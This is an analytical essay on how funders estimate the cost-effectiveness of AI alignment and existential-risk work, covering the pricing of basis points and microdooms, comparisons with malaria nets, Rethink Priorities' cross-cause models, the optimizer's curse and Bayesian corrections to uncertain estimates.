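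Zhang had worked backwards from a project he declined to name, which people had come to regard as worth funding over the previous few years. In September 2022 he added that the numbers were off the cuff, that he now saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them, and that he worried about other people basing large decisions on them. In *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, SoGive quoted this warning in full but still adopted a tentative standard of about $1 billion, the median of the answers to Zhang's question and a few similar estimates. These estimates are less independent than they seem, since many of the people who made them had read each other's answers.

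Some of the other respondents explained how they reached their figures. Simon Skade guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century was 10%, and that it would be 10.13% if the effective altruism movement lost $2 billion of its $50 billion. This implies that reducing the risk by one basis point is worth about $154 million. Zach Stein-Perlman first arrived at $50 million by asking what sum could comfortably buy a basis point. He lowered his figure to about $25 million after deciding that he wouldn't take $50 million away from existing projects in exchange for one. Comparing a figure with existing projects is a useful test, because naming a generous price to be on the safe side also implies that those projects achieve very little per dollar.

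At the other end, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a figure of $200 trillion per world saved in a podcast interview, or $20 billion per basis point. Zhang found this confusing because it was far from what Open Philanthropy seemed willing to pay. A commenter explained that Cotra's figure was a deliberately conservative estimate for work on responding to new pathogens, and that Cotra considered work on AI risk more cost-effective.

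Sempere thinks that much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. They may be estimating how much a basis point is worth, how much one could pay for it before the money would do more good in global health, or how little the best available projects would need to reduce risk by that much. Sempere's example is a pair of headphones that seemed to provide at least $6,000 of value. Paying that much would be a mistake, because excellent headphones cost less than $500. A funder choosing between projects that reduce existential risk likewise needs to know what the best available projects cost per basis point, which can be far below the other two figures.

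Economists have mostly estimated how much reducing the risk is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the values that people implicitly put on their own lives, which imply that they would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is $1,000 per person for each basis point, or about $330 billion for a country of 330 million. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even without counting future generations. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about this work, asked how much risk reduction a dollar was supposed to buy. Jones's case for spending does depend on how effective the money is, but people's willingness to pay shows only that reducing the risk would be worth a great deal, not how much reduction a dollar buys.

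Sempere tried to derive lower and upper limits on what a funder should pay to reduce existential risk. For the lower limit, Sempere imagined that everyone trying to reduce the risk spent all their money, estimated at $3 billion to $15 billion, and removed the entire risk, estimated at 7 to 30%. This would be an excellent result and would cost about $5.4 million per basis point, so Sempere would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For the upper limit, Sempere imagined a project that employed 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and took the risk from 100% to zero, at a cost of about $3 billion per basis point. Sempere would reject work that costs more than this because it could not solve the problem even if all of humanity took part.

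Of the estimates in the table, only the one for a field of 350 people is below the lower limit, and only Hasan's mistaken one is above the upper limit. The lower limit rises with the money available, so a field with twice the funds could afford to pay twice as much. The limits are far enough apart to tolerate errors of a factor of two or three. In the same review, Sempere takes an example from the research group Rethink Priorities, in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6%, and converts it to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, which gives $133 million to $333 million per basis point, so either the budget or the price must be wrong.

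### When nobody has measured the total

Top-down models all depend on a total that no one has observed. Hasan's 5% benefit from each doubling of research came from a forum commenter's suggestion of 5 to 10%, and Hasan wrote that "Nobody has measured it empirically". Sempere arrived at a maximum of 2 percentage points by deciding that the field's effect was definitely less than 50, 20, 10 and 5. The 2023 model implies that 350 people had already achieved five times that maximum. SoGive concluded that outside evaluators have no clearly reliable way to estimate how much one project has reduced risk, and suggested applying thresholds to whole categories of work instead. That would avoid some false precision, but no one has observed the effect of a category either.

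One reply is that the total often cancels out in comparisons within the field, as a shared unit cancels out in relative values. The total matters only when the alternative is outside the field, such as funding another cause or saving the money for later.

A second reply is to work backwards to the total risk reduction that would justify the spending. At Zhang's $100 million per basis point, a microdoom is worth $1 million, so a career costing $2 million must avert at least two. In the 2023 model with 2,000 people, that requires a field of 100,000 to be able to cut risk by 4.6 percentage points instead of 20. At $1 billion per basis point, 0.46 points would be enough. Nobody can measure these quantities either, but it is easier to judge whether the total is above or below 0.46 points than to estimate it. Someone who thinks current research will be useless for much more capable systems can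 reject even the lower figure, in which case the disagreement is about whether that research will carry over.

Neither reply helps if the total is negative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, told Hasan that all the difficulty lies in making one's impact positive, because even nonsense draws attention from better work. Dickens believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise and so speeding up its development. Sempere also worried that people concerned about AI safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but modelled only the positive effects, reasoning that technical safety research was relatively harmless.

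Hasan suggested adding the possibility of harm to the calculator, such as a 90% chance that each doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8% instead of 10%, so a modest chance of harm makes little difference. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero at any level of funding. Dickens replied that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. That seems right, since such a theory would help a funder pick projects with better odds, whereas a field-wide average assumes every project is equally likely to do harm.

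*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) suggests that the marginal effect of safety work could be close to zero even if the total effect is large and positive. It argues that AI companies pay for safety work until another dollar of it brings them no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity pays for research the companies would have wanted anyway, such as training models not to take harmful actions, the companies can spend less on it themselves. Safety work that prevents small, visible accidents may also weaken the pressure for regulation that those accidents would have created. The argument applies much less to ambitious alignment research with no immediate commercial use, or to methods for verifying international treaties.

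The marginal effect would be exactly zero only if companies adjusted fully and quickly. The post acknowledges that adjustment can be slow and uneven, and that people who care about catastrophe may do the work better than commercial incentives require. The argument still points to a weakness in the models, which apply a single replaceability discount, or none, to everyone. If 5% of the work on a commercially useful technique is a real addition, compared with 80% of the work on treaty verification, then a verification researcher adds 16 times as much as a technique researcher whom the 2023 model values equally.

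## Comparing alignment research with other causes

To compare a cut in existential risk with malaria nets or better conditions for hens, an evaluator has to express them all in the same unit, usually lives or years of healthy life. If only people alive today count, averting a microdoom saves a millionth of 8 billion people, or 8,000 expected lives. At an illustrative $5,000 per life, a good global health charity would need $40 million to save as many. A donor who wants to save lives should then prefer alignment research if it averts a microdoom for less than $40 million, or a basis point for less than $4 billion.

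Most estimates of what risk reduction costs pass this test easily.

| Estimate | Cost of a basis point | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model, field of 350 | $4 million | $5 |
| 2023 model, field of 2,000 | $23 million | $29 |
| Sempere's top-down median | $26.7 million | $33 |
| Hasan, with a 25% risk | $120 million | $150 |
| Hasan, with a 0.75% risk | $3.9 billion | $4,900 |

Even with Hasan's mistaken input, which made the risk of catastrophe 33 times too low, alignment research comes out about equal to malaria nets. But converting a guess about what the whole field can achieve into lives saved doesn't make the guess more reliable.

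Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, made a similar comparison but was less impressed. Lifland estimated that existential risk work saves a life for $125 to $1,250, compared with $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. Because the numbers were so rough, Lifland concluded that making existential risk a clear priority may require caring about future people. However, Lifland's range comes from Zhang's figure of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction. A commenter pointed out that this was what Zhang thought funders should be willing to pay, not an estimate of what any project achieves.

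Another commenter, who had covered the question in a newsletter for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. The first percentage point might cost $10 billion, but the next might cost more than $100 billion. If the world eventually spends hundreds of billions on the problem, an extra dollar may do little more good than one spent on malaria nets, even if the first dollars did far more.

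Governments pay much more than $5,000 to save a life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, the same figure used in Jones's estimate. Averting a microdoom saves 330 expected lives in a country of 330 million, which is worth $3.3 billion to the United States alone. That is about 80 times the $40 million above, even though it counts only Americans, because the value per life is 2,000 times higher. A government can reasonably use the $3.3 billion to decide whether to spend public money on AI risk. A donor who used it would pay up to about $400,000 for each life saved worldwide, when bed nets could save one for $5,000.

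### From lives to life-years

Counting lives overstates the loss to people alive today if the catastrophe is decades away, because by then many of them will have died and the rest will be older. A rough calculation from April 2026 allows for this by counting life-years. Its pessimistic version gives 8.3 billion people 40 more years each and assumes extinction in 30 years, so preventing it would save everyone's last 10 years, or 83 billion life-years. The field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, and this takes 10,000 researchers 20 years. A year of one person's research therefore saves

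83 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 / (10,000 × 20) ≈ 40 life-years

or about one life, slightly less than the calculation's author expected from a £3,000 donation to charity.

In the central version, people live longer, the population grows, and extinction happens in ten years, which puts about 500 billion life-years at stake. A field of 2,500 people has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% within five years. Under these assumptions, each researcher saves a million life-years per year of work, or one life every five minutes.

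The central result is about 24,000 times the pessimistic one. The life-years at stake account for a factor of six. The remaining factor of 4,000 comes from guesses about how much the field reduces risk and how many people and years that takes. The calculation also treats a 5% cut in extinction risk as a cut of five percentage points, which is correct only if extinction is otherwise certain. If the risk were 10% and the field removed a twentieth of it, the central result would be a tenth as large. Both results give the average effect per researcher, not the effect of adding one more.

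### Future generations and recurring risk

Counting people who are not yet born can greatly raise the value of averting a microdoom. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, even if humanity never settles space. Averting a microdoom would then save ten billion expected lives instead of 8,000. At $5,000 a life, that would be worth $50 trillion.

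In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations of this kind make three mistakes: they use the cumulative risk over the whole future instead of the risk in each period, they leave out background risk from other sources, and they don't account for how populations actually change.

A simple model shows why the period matters. Suppose that N people live in each century, and that each century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. The value of averting one microdoom now is therefore

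N / (1,000,000 × r) lives

With 10 billion people per century and a 20% risk per century, the estimate is 50,000 lives, far short of ten billion. To reach Bostrom's enormous future, humanity would have to keep the risk low for a very long time. Even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 1,000 centuries would require cutting the risk from 20% per century to about 1.4% and holding it there, which a research project today can't do for later generations.

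Background risk limits the benefit further. If AI causes half of the 20% risk per century, solving alignment completely and forever still leaves a 10% risk, and the expected future grows from five centuries to ten. The population, N, may also be much smaller than the number of people the Earth could support, especially if birth rates stay low.

In the same model, a project that removes 1% of this century's risk saves 100 million expected lives whether that risk is 20% or 2%. The project averts 2,000 microdooms at 20% risk and only 200 at 2%, but averting each one is worth ten times as much at 2% because the future is then ten times as long. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that across a range of models, pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

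The usual reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, it will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives the current, unusually dangerous period. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argued that even a modest chance of this leaves the expected value extremely large. If there is a 1% chance that 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, averting a microdoom saves 100 million expected lives, or 2,000 times as many as in the constant-risk model. The calculation is right, but nearly all the value then comes from a scenario that the evaluator thinks is 99% likely to be wrong. Better forecasts of AI risk won't settle whether to act on such numbers, because that is a question about expected value itself.

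| Who counts, and what the future holds | Lives saved per microdoom | Value at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,000 | $40 million |
| All generations, 20% risk every century | 50,000 | $250 million |
| All generations, 1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives | 100 million | $500 billion |
| All generations, 10¹⁶ lives expected | 10 billion | $50 trillion |

Thorstad's corrections weaken the last row most. Even with them, alignment research is no worse than malaria nets, since the constant-risk model still gives a microdoom six times the value it has for people alive now. But the corrections mean that a funder can't ignore costs and chances of success just because the future is vast.

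### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. Averting one DALY means gaining a year of healthy human life. Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations of values and calculates a result for each.

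For an existential risk project, the model also simulates what happens in the world in each draw. In many draws, no catastrophe threatens in the coming decades, or one happens despite the project, so the money achieves nothing. In a few, the project saves humanity, and in a few others it backfires and causes extinction. The project changes the risk only for a few decades, so its long-run value comes from getting humanity through that period. By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users can extend this to include the settlement of other star systems.

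If the future is long, existential risk projects have by far the highest expected value, but the estimate varies between simulation runs and can even change sign. As a simplified example, suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing it. A run of 150,000 draws will contain 1.5 rescues and 0.75 disasters on average. By chance, about one run in five will contain more disasters than rescues, although the project is twice as likely to help as to harm. Rethink Priorities found that its own results stabilized only after billions of draws.

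Drawing more samples can't fix errors in the inputs. The value depends mostly on when humanity's successors die out and how fast they spread through space, both of which Rethink Priorities says are radically uncertain. The model also samples each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where people would have settled space quickly, the expected value could be massively negative.

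A companion report by Rethink Priorities (2023) avoids the distant future by counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. It describes a $100 million project with four inputs: the chance that it has any effect (e), the chance that an effect is good (g), the size of a backfire relative to a success (m), and the basis points that a success averts per $1 billion (B). The expected reduction in risk is

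e × [g − (1 − g) × m] × B

In the report's fourth scenario, e and g are both 90%, m ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, and B ranges from 0.5 to 5. Those ranges have means of about 0.28 and 2.0, which gives 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. With 8 billion people over about 150 years, 1.2 trillion life-years are at stake, so $1,000 buys about 190 of them (the published figure is 188).

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
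|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |

Malaria nets avert 19 DALYs per $1,000 in the same report. Campaigns to free hens from cages avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 if hens have the capacity for welfare that Rethink Priorities estimates, or 73 if their capacity is much lower. Most of the scenarios are therefore more cost-effective than nets, but the plausible ones are more cost-effective than the hen campaigns only for someone who gives hens little weight.

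Rethink Priorities is much more cautious about costs than the people who estimated microdooms from the size of the field. It considers scenario 10, in which averting a basis point costs about $14 million, implausible. The 2023 model with 2,000 researchers gives $23 million, and Sempere's median is $26.7 million. Hasan's corrected figure of $120 million is closer to the $140 million of scenario 7, which Rethink Priorities rates as possible but not conservative. A donor who accepts these plausibility ratings should doubt the lowest cost estimates, whether or not they think future generations count.

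Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, but in scenario 5 any effect has a 45% chance of being harmful. Some donors especially dislike the possibility that their money will do nothing or make things worse. Even a slight aversion of this kind makes scenario 5 worse than doing nothing, while scenario 4 stays positive. Oddly, the published result for scenario 7 is negative in one of the two versions of this test, even though it differs from scenario 4 only in averting more risk. This may be another artifact of simulating very rare events.

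### The evidence behind a GiveWell figure

GiveWell's estimates rest on much more work than Zhang's price for a basis point. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that it judged at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which it originally derived from giving cash to poor households. GiveWell (2026) reports that its staff opened more than 200 formal investigations, spent tens of thousands of hours on them, and approved 131 grants worth $418 million. Those grants averaged about 16 times the benchmark. Zhang told Lifland that many of the intuitions behind that price came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking, followed by a few days of less careful thought and conversation.

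More hours would not close the gap. Zabel told Trazzi that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, whereas a field like mechanistic interpretability can become popular and fall out of favor within a few years. By the time a trial that long had measured the value of an alignment technique, researchers might have stopped using it.

The difference between 8 and 16 also affects the comparison. A donor deciding where to give the next dollar should compare alignment research with grants that only just meet GiveWell's funding threshold, not with its average grant. If the average grant saved a life for $5,000, one at the threshold would cost about $10,000 per life, and a microdoom would be worth $80 million instead of $40 million.

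It is hard to know how much to discount an estimate that rests on weak evidence. Suppose the true value of giving opportunities typically varies by a factor of ten around that of malaria nets. Someone calculates that an alignment project is 100 times as good as nets, but such calculations are typically wrong by a factor of 100. If both kinds of variation are lognormal, the project's median value is about 2.5 times that of nets. Its mean is still about 21 times, because a small chance of a very large value remains. So a heavy discount for weak evidence can remove most of an apparent advantage without reversing it. Reversing it would require a further reason, such as a real chance that the work does harm.

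### Estimates within a worldview

Zabel's other objection is that comparing GiveWell's charities with work on existential risk depends on philosophical questions, including population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On a total view, the loss from extinction includes everything that future generations would have enjoyed, while on many person-affecting views only the deaths of people already alive count, because people who never exist lose nothing. Zabel also raised the questions of whether welfare consists of happiness or satisfied preferences and how many beings with moral standing will exist in the far future, and mentioned acausal trade, the idea that agents who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

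A commenter asked Lifland whether estimates of how bad human extinction would be should count the fact that it would end all animal suffering and pleasure. Counting this could make extinction look much worse, or even good to someone who thinks farmed animals' suffering outweighs human happiness. Data on papers, researchers or evaluations can't settle how to weigh these effects.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested to Trazzi that evaluators first state their assumptions, then estimate what an extra million dollars would do under them. In the 2023 model with 2,000 researchers, $1 million averts about 4.3 microdooms. A donor who accepts that model and counts only people alive today could expect to save about 35,000 lives, compared with 200 from malaria nets. A donor with the same ethics who thinks today's techniques will be useless on far more capable systems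 would expect to save none. Nanda thought it might be productive to group worldviews into clusters and ask what makes sense in each. Two people could then agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to donate.

Many donors, however, are unsure which worldview is right. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched two tools for them: the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among health, animal and catastrophic risk funds, and the Donor Compass, a quiz that produces a split based on the user's beliefs. The options include an AI safety fund run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, which Rethink Priorities scores by the number of life-years the fund is expected to save. At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund's split drew on 14 worldviews, each with a set of moral weights, an attitude to risk, and a weight for effects in each of six periods, the last beginning 500 years from now.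 Rethink Priorities gave each worldview a credence, the probability that it is correct.

The method of combining worldviews can matter as much as the worldviews themselves. Suppose one worldview with 10% credence assigns value only to AI safety, at a million units per dollar, and another with 90% credence assigns value only to malaria nets, at 20 units per dollar. Averaging by credence gives AI safety 100,000 units per dollar and nets 18, so AI safety gets the whole budget. Nash bargaining chooses the split that maximizes the product of the two worldviews' gains, each raised to the power of that worldview's credence. AI safety then gets 10% of the money, and would still get 10% if the million were a billion. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that takes a weighted average of six such methods and allocates the budget $2 million at a time, lowering each fund's score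 as it receives money.

This is partly why the fund doesn't give everything to AI safety. In the launch version, giving any real weight to effects more than 500 years away made catastrophic risk funds look enormously valuable, but five of the 14 worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, ignored everything after the first century. Even a donor who gives the distant future 1% weight or more might avoid AI safety work if they are very risk-averse, because a mistake that made extinction more likely would do so much harm.

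Some of the inputs are still rough. The launch version cut the scores of funds outside AI safety by 40%, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make their work irrelevant. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities chose the 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. A reader doubted that such a model should send 46% of the money to animal welfare when AI is advancing so fast. Davis replied that raising the cut to 90% would barely increase the share for AI safety, since diminishing returns and attitudes to risk also limit that share.

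Another reader, Nick Laing, objected that too many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk. Davis answered that some people in each of the three fields had complained of a bias towards at least one of the others, and he asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong. That is a fair request, which critics can meet because the inputs are published. But Laing's worry is also reasonable, because a model with so many judgment calls can be biased even when each input looks reasonable.

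According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* announcement, the fund had distributed a little over $700,000 after its first round. Its developers are less confident in how it divides money among AI, biological and nuclear risks than in the rest of the allocation, because that division depends on how much of the total extinction risk they assign to each.

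## How much the numbers move when assumptions change

Research-year counts, microdoom models and cross-cause comparisons all multiply several uncertain inputs, so the same arithmetic governs their errors.

Suppose a model multiplies five inputs, and the top of each input's 90% interval is ten times the bottom. If the errors are independent and lognormal, their variances add on the log scale. Each input's interval is one order of magnitude wide, so the product's 90% interval is √5, or about 2.2, orders of magnitude wide. The top of that interval is about 170 times the bottom, far less than the 100,000 times that multiplying the endpoints would give.

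However, errors in the guesses are often correlated. Someone who is too optimistic about a research agenda may overestimate the chance that it works, the chance that companies adopt it and the amount of danger it removes. If each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the product's interval spans a factor of about 7,500. An error in a single input also changes the result by the same factor, which is why Hasan's wrong risk figure changed the answer 33-fold.

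### Why wider ranges give higher estimates

Suppose an agenda would avert between 0.001 and 0.1 basis points of risk. The median is 0.01, but rare high values raise the mean to about 0.027.

Suppose the estimator decides that this range was overconfident and widens it to between 0.0001 and 1. The median stays at 0.01, but the mean rises to 0.50, about 19 times what it was, so the agenda looks far better only because the estimator is less certain about it. Much of the increase comes from the far upper end of the lognormal curve, which the estimator may never have thought about. If the agenda could achieve at most one basis point, capping the distribution there cuts the mean to 0.11. An estimate with wide ranges therefore needs an explicit argument about the best case.

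Correlated inputs raise the mean too. With the five inputs above, the mean of the product is 3.4 times the median if the errors are independent, and 39 times if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying the five means gives the correct mean only in the independent case.

### Picking the luckiest error

Funders usually compare many projects and choose the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this makes the winner's estimate too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three grants are equally good, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one unit. The highest estimate will be 0.85 units too high on average. If the unit is an order of magnitude, the winner typically looks seven times as good as it is, or about 110 times as good if there are 30 equal grants.

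The chosen option's value is overestimated less when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 units when the three true values are one unit apart, more than twice the figure first printed. The best option is still chosen 73% of the time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, explains that the decision may be good even though the value attached to it is too high. That is some comfort to a funder choosing among similar proposals, but the overestimate still matters to a funder who wants to compare the winning proposal with malaria nets.

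Decisions also get worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. Half had estimation errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives, and half had errors four times as large. A charity from the noisier half ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Choosing the top charity from the less noisy half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the top charity overall. This result assumes that the two groups are equally good on average, which someone who favours alignment research over nets would deny.

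### Correcting for the luck

The usual correction combines an estimate with a prior, meaning what the evaluator believed about grants of this kind beforehand. Let θ be the base-10 logarithm of a grant's true value relative to a typical grant, and let x be the logarithm of the estimate. The prior for θ is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation s. By Bayes's rule, the most likely θ is the one that minimises

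θ²/τ² + (x − θ)²/s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = x × τ² / (τ² + s²)

If true values typically vary by one order of magnitude and estimates are typically off by two, the corrected estimate keeps only a fifth of the original's distance from the typical grant, measured in orders of magnitude. An estimate of 1,000 times the typical grant is three orders of magnitude above it, so the corrected value is 0.6 orders of magnitude above it, or about 4 times the typical grant. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, used the same two spreads and cut an estimate of 20,000 to about 7.

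These corrected values are medians. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to an argument by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, points out that a lognormal distribution has a higher mean than median. Here the mean is about 33. Using the mean instead of the median can reverse a decision. Suppose a well-tested project has an estimate of 10 with an error of only half an order of magnitude. Its corrected median is 6.3 and its mean is about 11. It has a 58% chance of being better than the rough project, but the rough project has three times the expected value.

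Karnofsky had set out the case for such corrections in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant whose 200 reviews average 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews averaging 5, and Karnofsky thought donors should judge charities the same way. In the post's formal model, for which Dario Amodei supplied the mathematics, values follow a normal distribution on a linear scale. An estimate of X with an error as large as X then shrinks to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller value. Karnofsky concluded that rules of thumb such as dividing an estimate by ten could be much too lenient.

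That result depends on the normal distribution's very thin tails. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* calculates that, in this model, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of zero. A donor who starts from this prior has practically ruled out exceptional projects before seeing any evidence. The reply also considers an all-or-nothing model, in which an estimate is either right or worthless. If an estimate of 1,000 has a 5% chance of being right, its expected value is 50. This model seems to describe some alignment research reasonably well, such as a technique that either works on much more capable systems or doesn't, although the value of success is still a guess.

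Estimators also risk correcting twice. If they lowered a number because it looked too good, that number already reflects the prior. Dickens noticed that he had widened the error ranges in his own work to reflect general scepticism and then applied a sceptical prior as well. GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on one experiment, and titotal thinks correcting that estimate further for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake.

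### How much do projects really differ?

The formula's output depends heavily on the width of the prior. The formula gives these results for an estimate of 1,000 times the typical grant, with an error of two orders of magnitude.

| Spread of true values, in orders of magnitude | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 33 |
| 2 | 32 | 6,300 |

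The mean in the last row is higher than the original estimate because, under a prior this wide, the average grant is worth about 40,000 times the typical one. Few people would accept that ratio, which is a reason to distrust the far tail of a wide lognormal prior.

Brian Tomasik, whose essay Hillebrandt had raised with Sempere, would be near the top of the table. Tomasik argues that charities, even those in different fields, rarely differ by more than 10 to 100 times in expected value. One reason is that side effects narrow the gap. If one charity scores 1,000 on its main effect and another scores 1, but both also train staff, spread ideas and influence other donors, the totals might be 1,030 and 7, which reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 147. Another reason is that other donors tend to find an outstanding project eventually, so one donor's money makes less difference there.

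*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replies that effects may multiply instead of adding. If total impact is the direct effect times the side effects, a charity with 1,000 times the direct effect of another has 1,000 times the expected impact. This holds only if the two kinds of effect are uncorrelated and the side effects are equally large on average for both charities. For alignment research, multiplication seems right for the main path to impact, since even an excellent tool prevents no harm if nobody uses it. However, training a young researcher has value even if the tool fails, so that value is added to the total.

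Data on health programmes only partly settle how heavy the tail is. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tested published estimates for 93 health interventions and found that a power law fitted them well, but so did a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail. Estimation errors also make the tail look fatter than it is. The variance of a set of estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, so if the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the true values is about 1.1. This correction can't be made for alignment research because nobody knows how large the errors are. Disagreement among evaluators is a poor guide to their size, since evaluators can share the same errors.

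Dickens chose a spread of 0.5 partly because it gave sensible answers for cases he had intuitions about, such as malaria nets and cash transfers. He rejected a power-law prior because one version implied that a dollar for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion in cash transfers. He admitted that this reasoning begs the question a little. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that evidence can't correct the shape of a fixed prior, and suggested a mixture of several priors. Dickens expected that giving even a 10% weight to the power law would greatly raise the value of extreme estimates. The suggestion of a mixture is sound in principle, but it requires deciding how much weight each prior should get.

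The same ratio of error to true spread determines how far estimates of the danger itself can be trusted. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated an evaluator ranking 100 threats, with errors of two orders of magnitude. The top-ranked threat was typically about 60,000 times less likely than estimated. A commenter objected that this result was almost inevitable because the true probabilities in the simulation spanned only about two orders of magnitude, while the estimates spanned eight. With a wider true spread and smaller errors, titotal still got an overestimate of more than 100 times. Another commenter replied that the model includes hardly any threats that really are likely, and that researchers have come to worry about AI through several separate arguments.

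The simulation can't show that forecasts of AI risk are too high, because its conclusion follows from spreads that nobody has measured. But an error in those forecasts would affect every model built on them. If Samotsvety's 25% forecast were 100 times too high, a basis point in Hasan's corrected model would cost $12 billion instead of $120 million.

### When the sign may be wrong

Using a prior on the log scale means assuming that a grant does some good. The philosopher Toby Ord noted in a comment on GiveWell's post that the lognormal distribution fails at the low end even for health programmes, because some do harm. The same problem applies to alignment research, which may speed up dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can even disagree about whether a particular grant does good or harm, as they did with the Oxford grant.

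Suppose a project is worth 10 units if it helps and has a 30% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

so a risk that most people would call modest removes 60% of the value. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the expected value is 1, and if three times as large, it is −2. The result also becomes more fragile as the two sides approach balance. With equal stakes, raising the chance of harm from 30% to 40% halves the expected value, from 4 to 2.

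Heavy tails make the sign even harder to determine. Suppose the benefit is 0.001 to 0.1 basis points, as in the earlier example, and the harm has the same range. With a 30% chance of harm, the project's expected value is about 0.011 basis points. If the top of the harm range is 1 instead of 0.1, the mean harm is 0.29 and the project's expected value falls to about −0.07, even though the project still has a 70% chance of helping.

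Funding many projects protects against net harm only if their chances of doing harm are independent. Consider a portfolio of 100 projects, each with a 70% chance of adding one unit of value and a 30% chance of subtracting one. If the chances are independent, the total will be about 40 and almost certainly positive. If one question, such as whether faster commercial progress is dangerous, determines whether all the projects help or harm, there is a 30% chance that the portfolio does 100 units of harm. The expected value is 40 in both cases. Alignment funders probably face something in between, since many projects would do harm in the same way.

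### Rankings, ratios and the inputs that matter

A value in basis points or lives is a model's least reliable output because it contains every error. Taking the ratio of two projects' values cancels the errors they share but combines the ones they don't. Suppose two projects each depend on five inputs with tenfold ranges. If four of the inputs are the same, the ratio's interval spans a factor of about 26, compared with 170 for either project alone. If none are the same, it spans a factor of about 1,450. The ratio is more certain than the individual values only if the projects share more than half of the error variance. Two papers on one agenda probably do, but a paper and a lobbying campaign may not.

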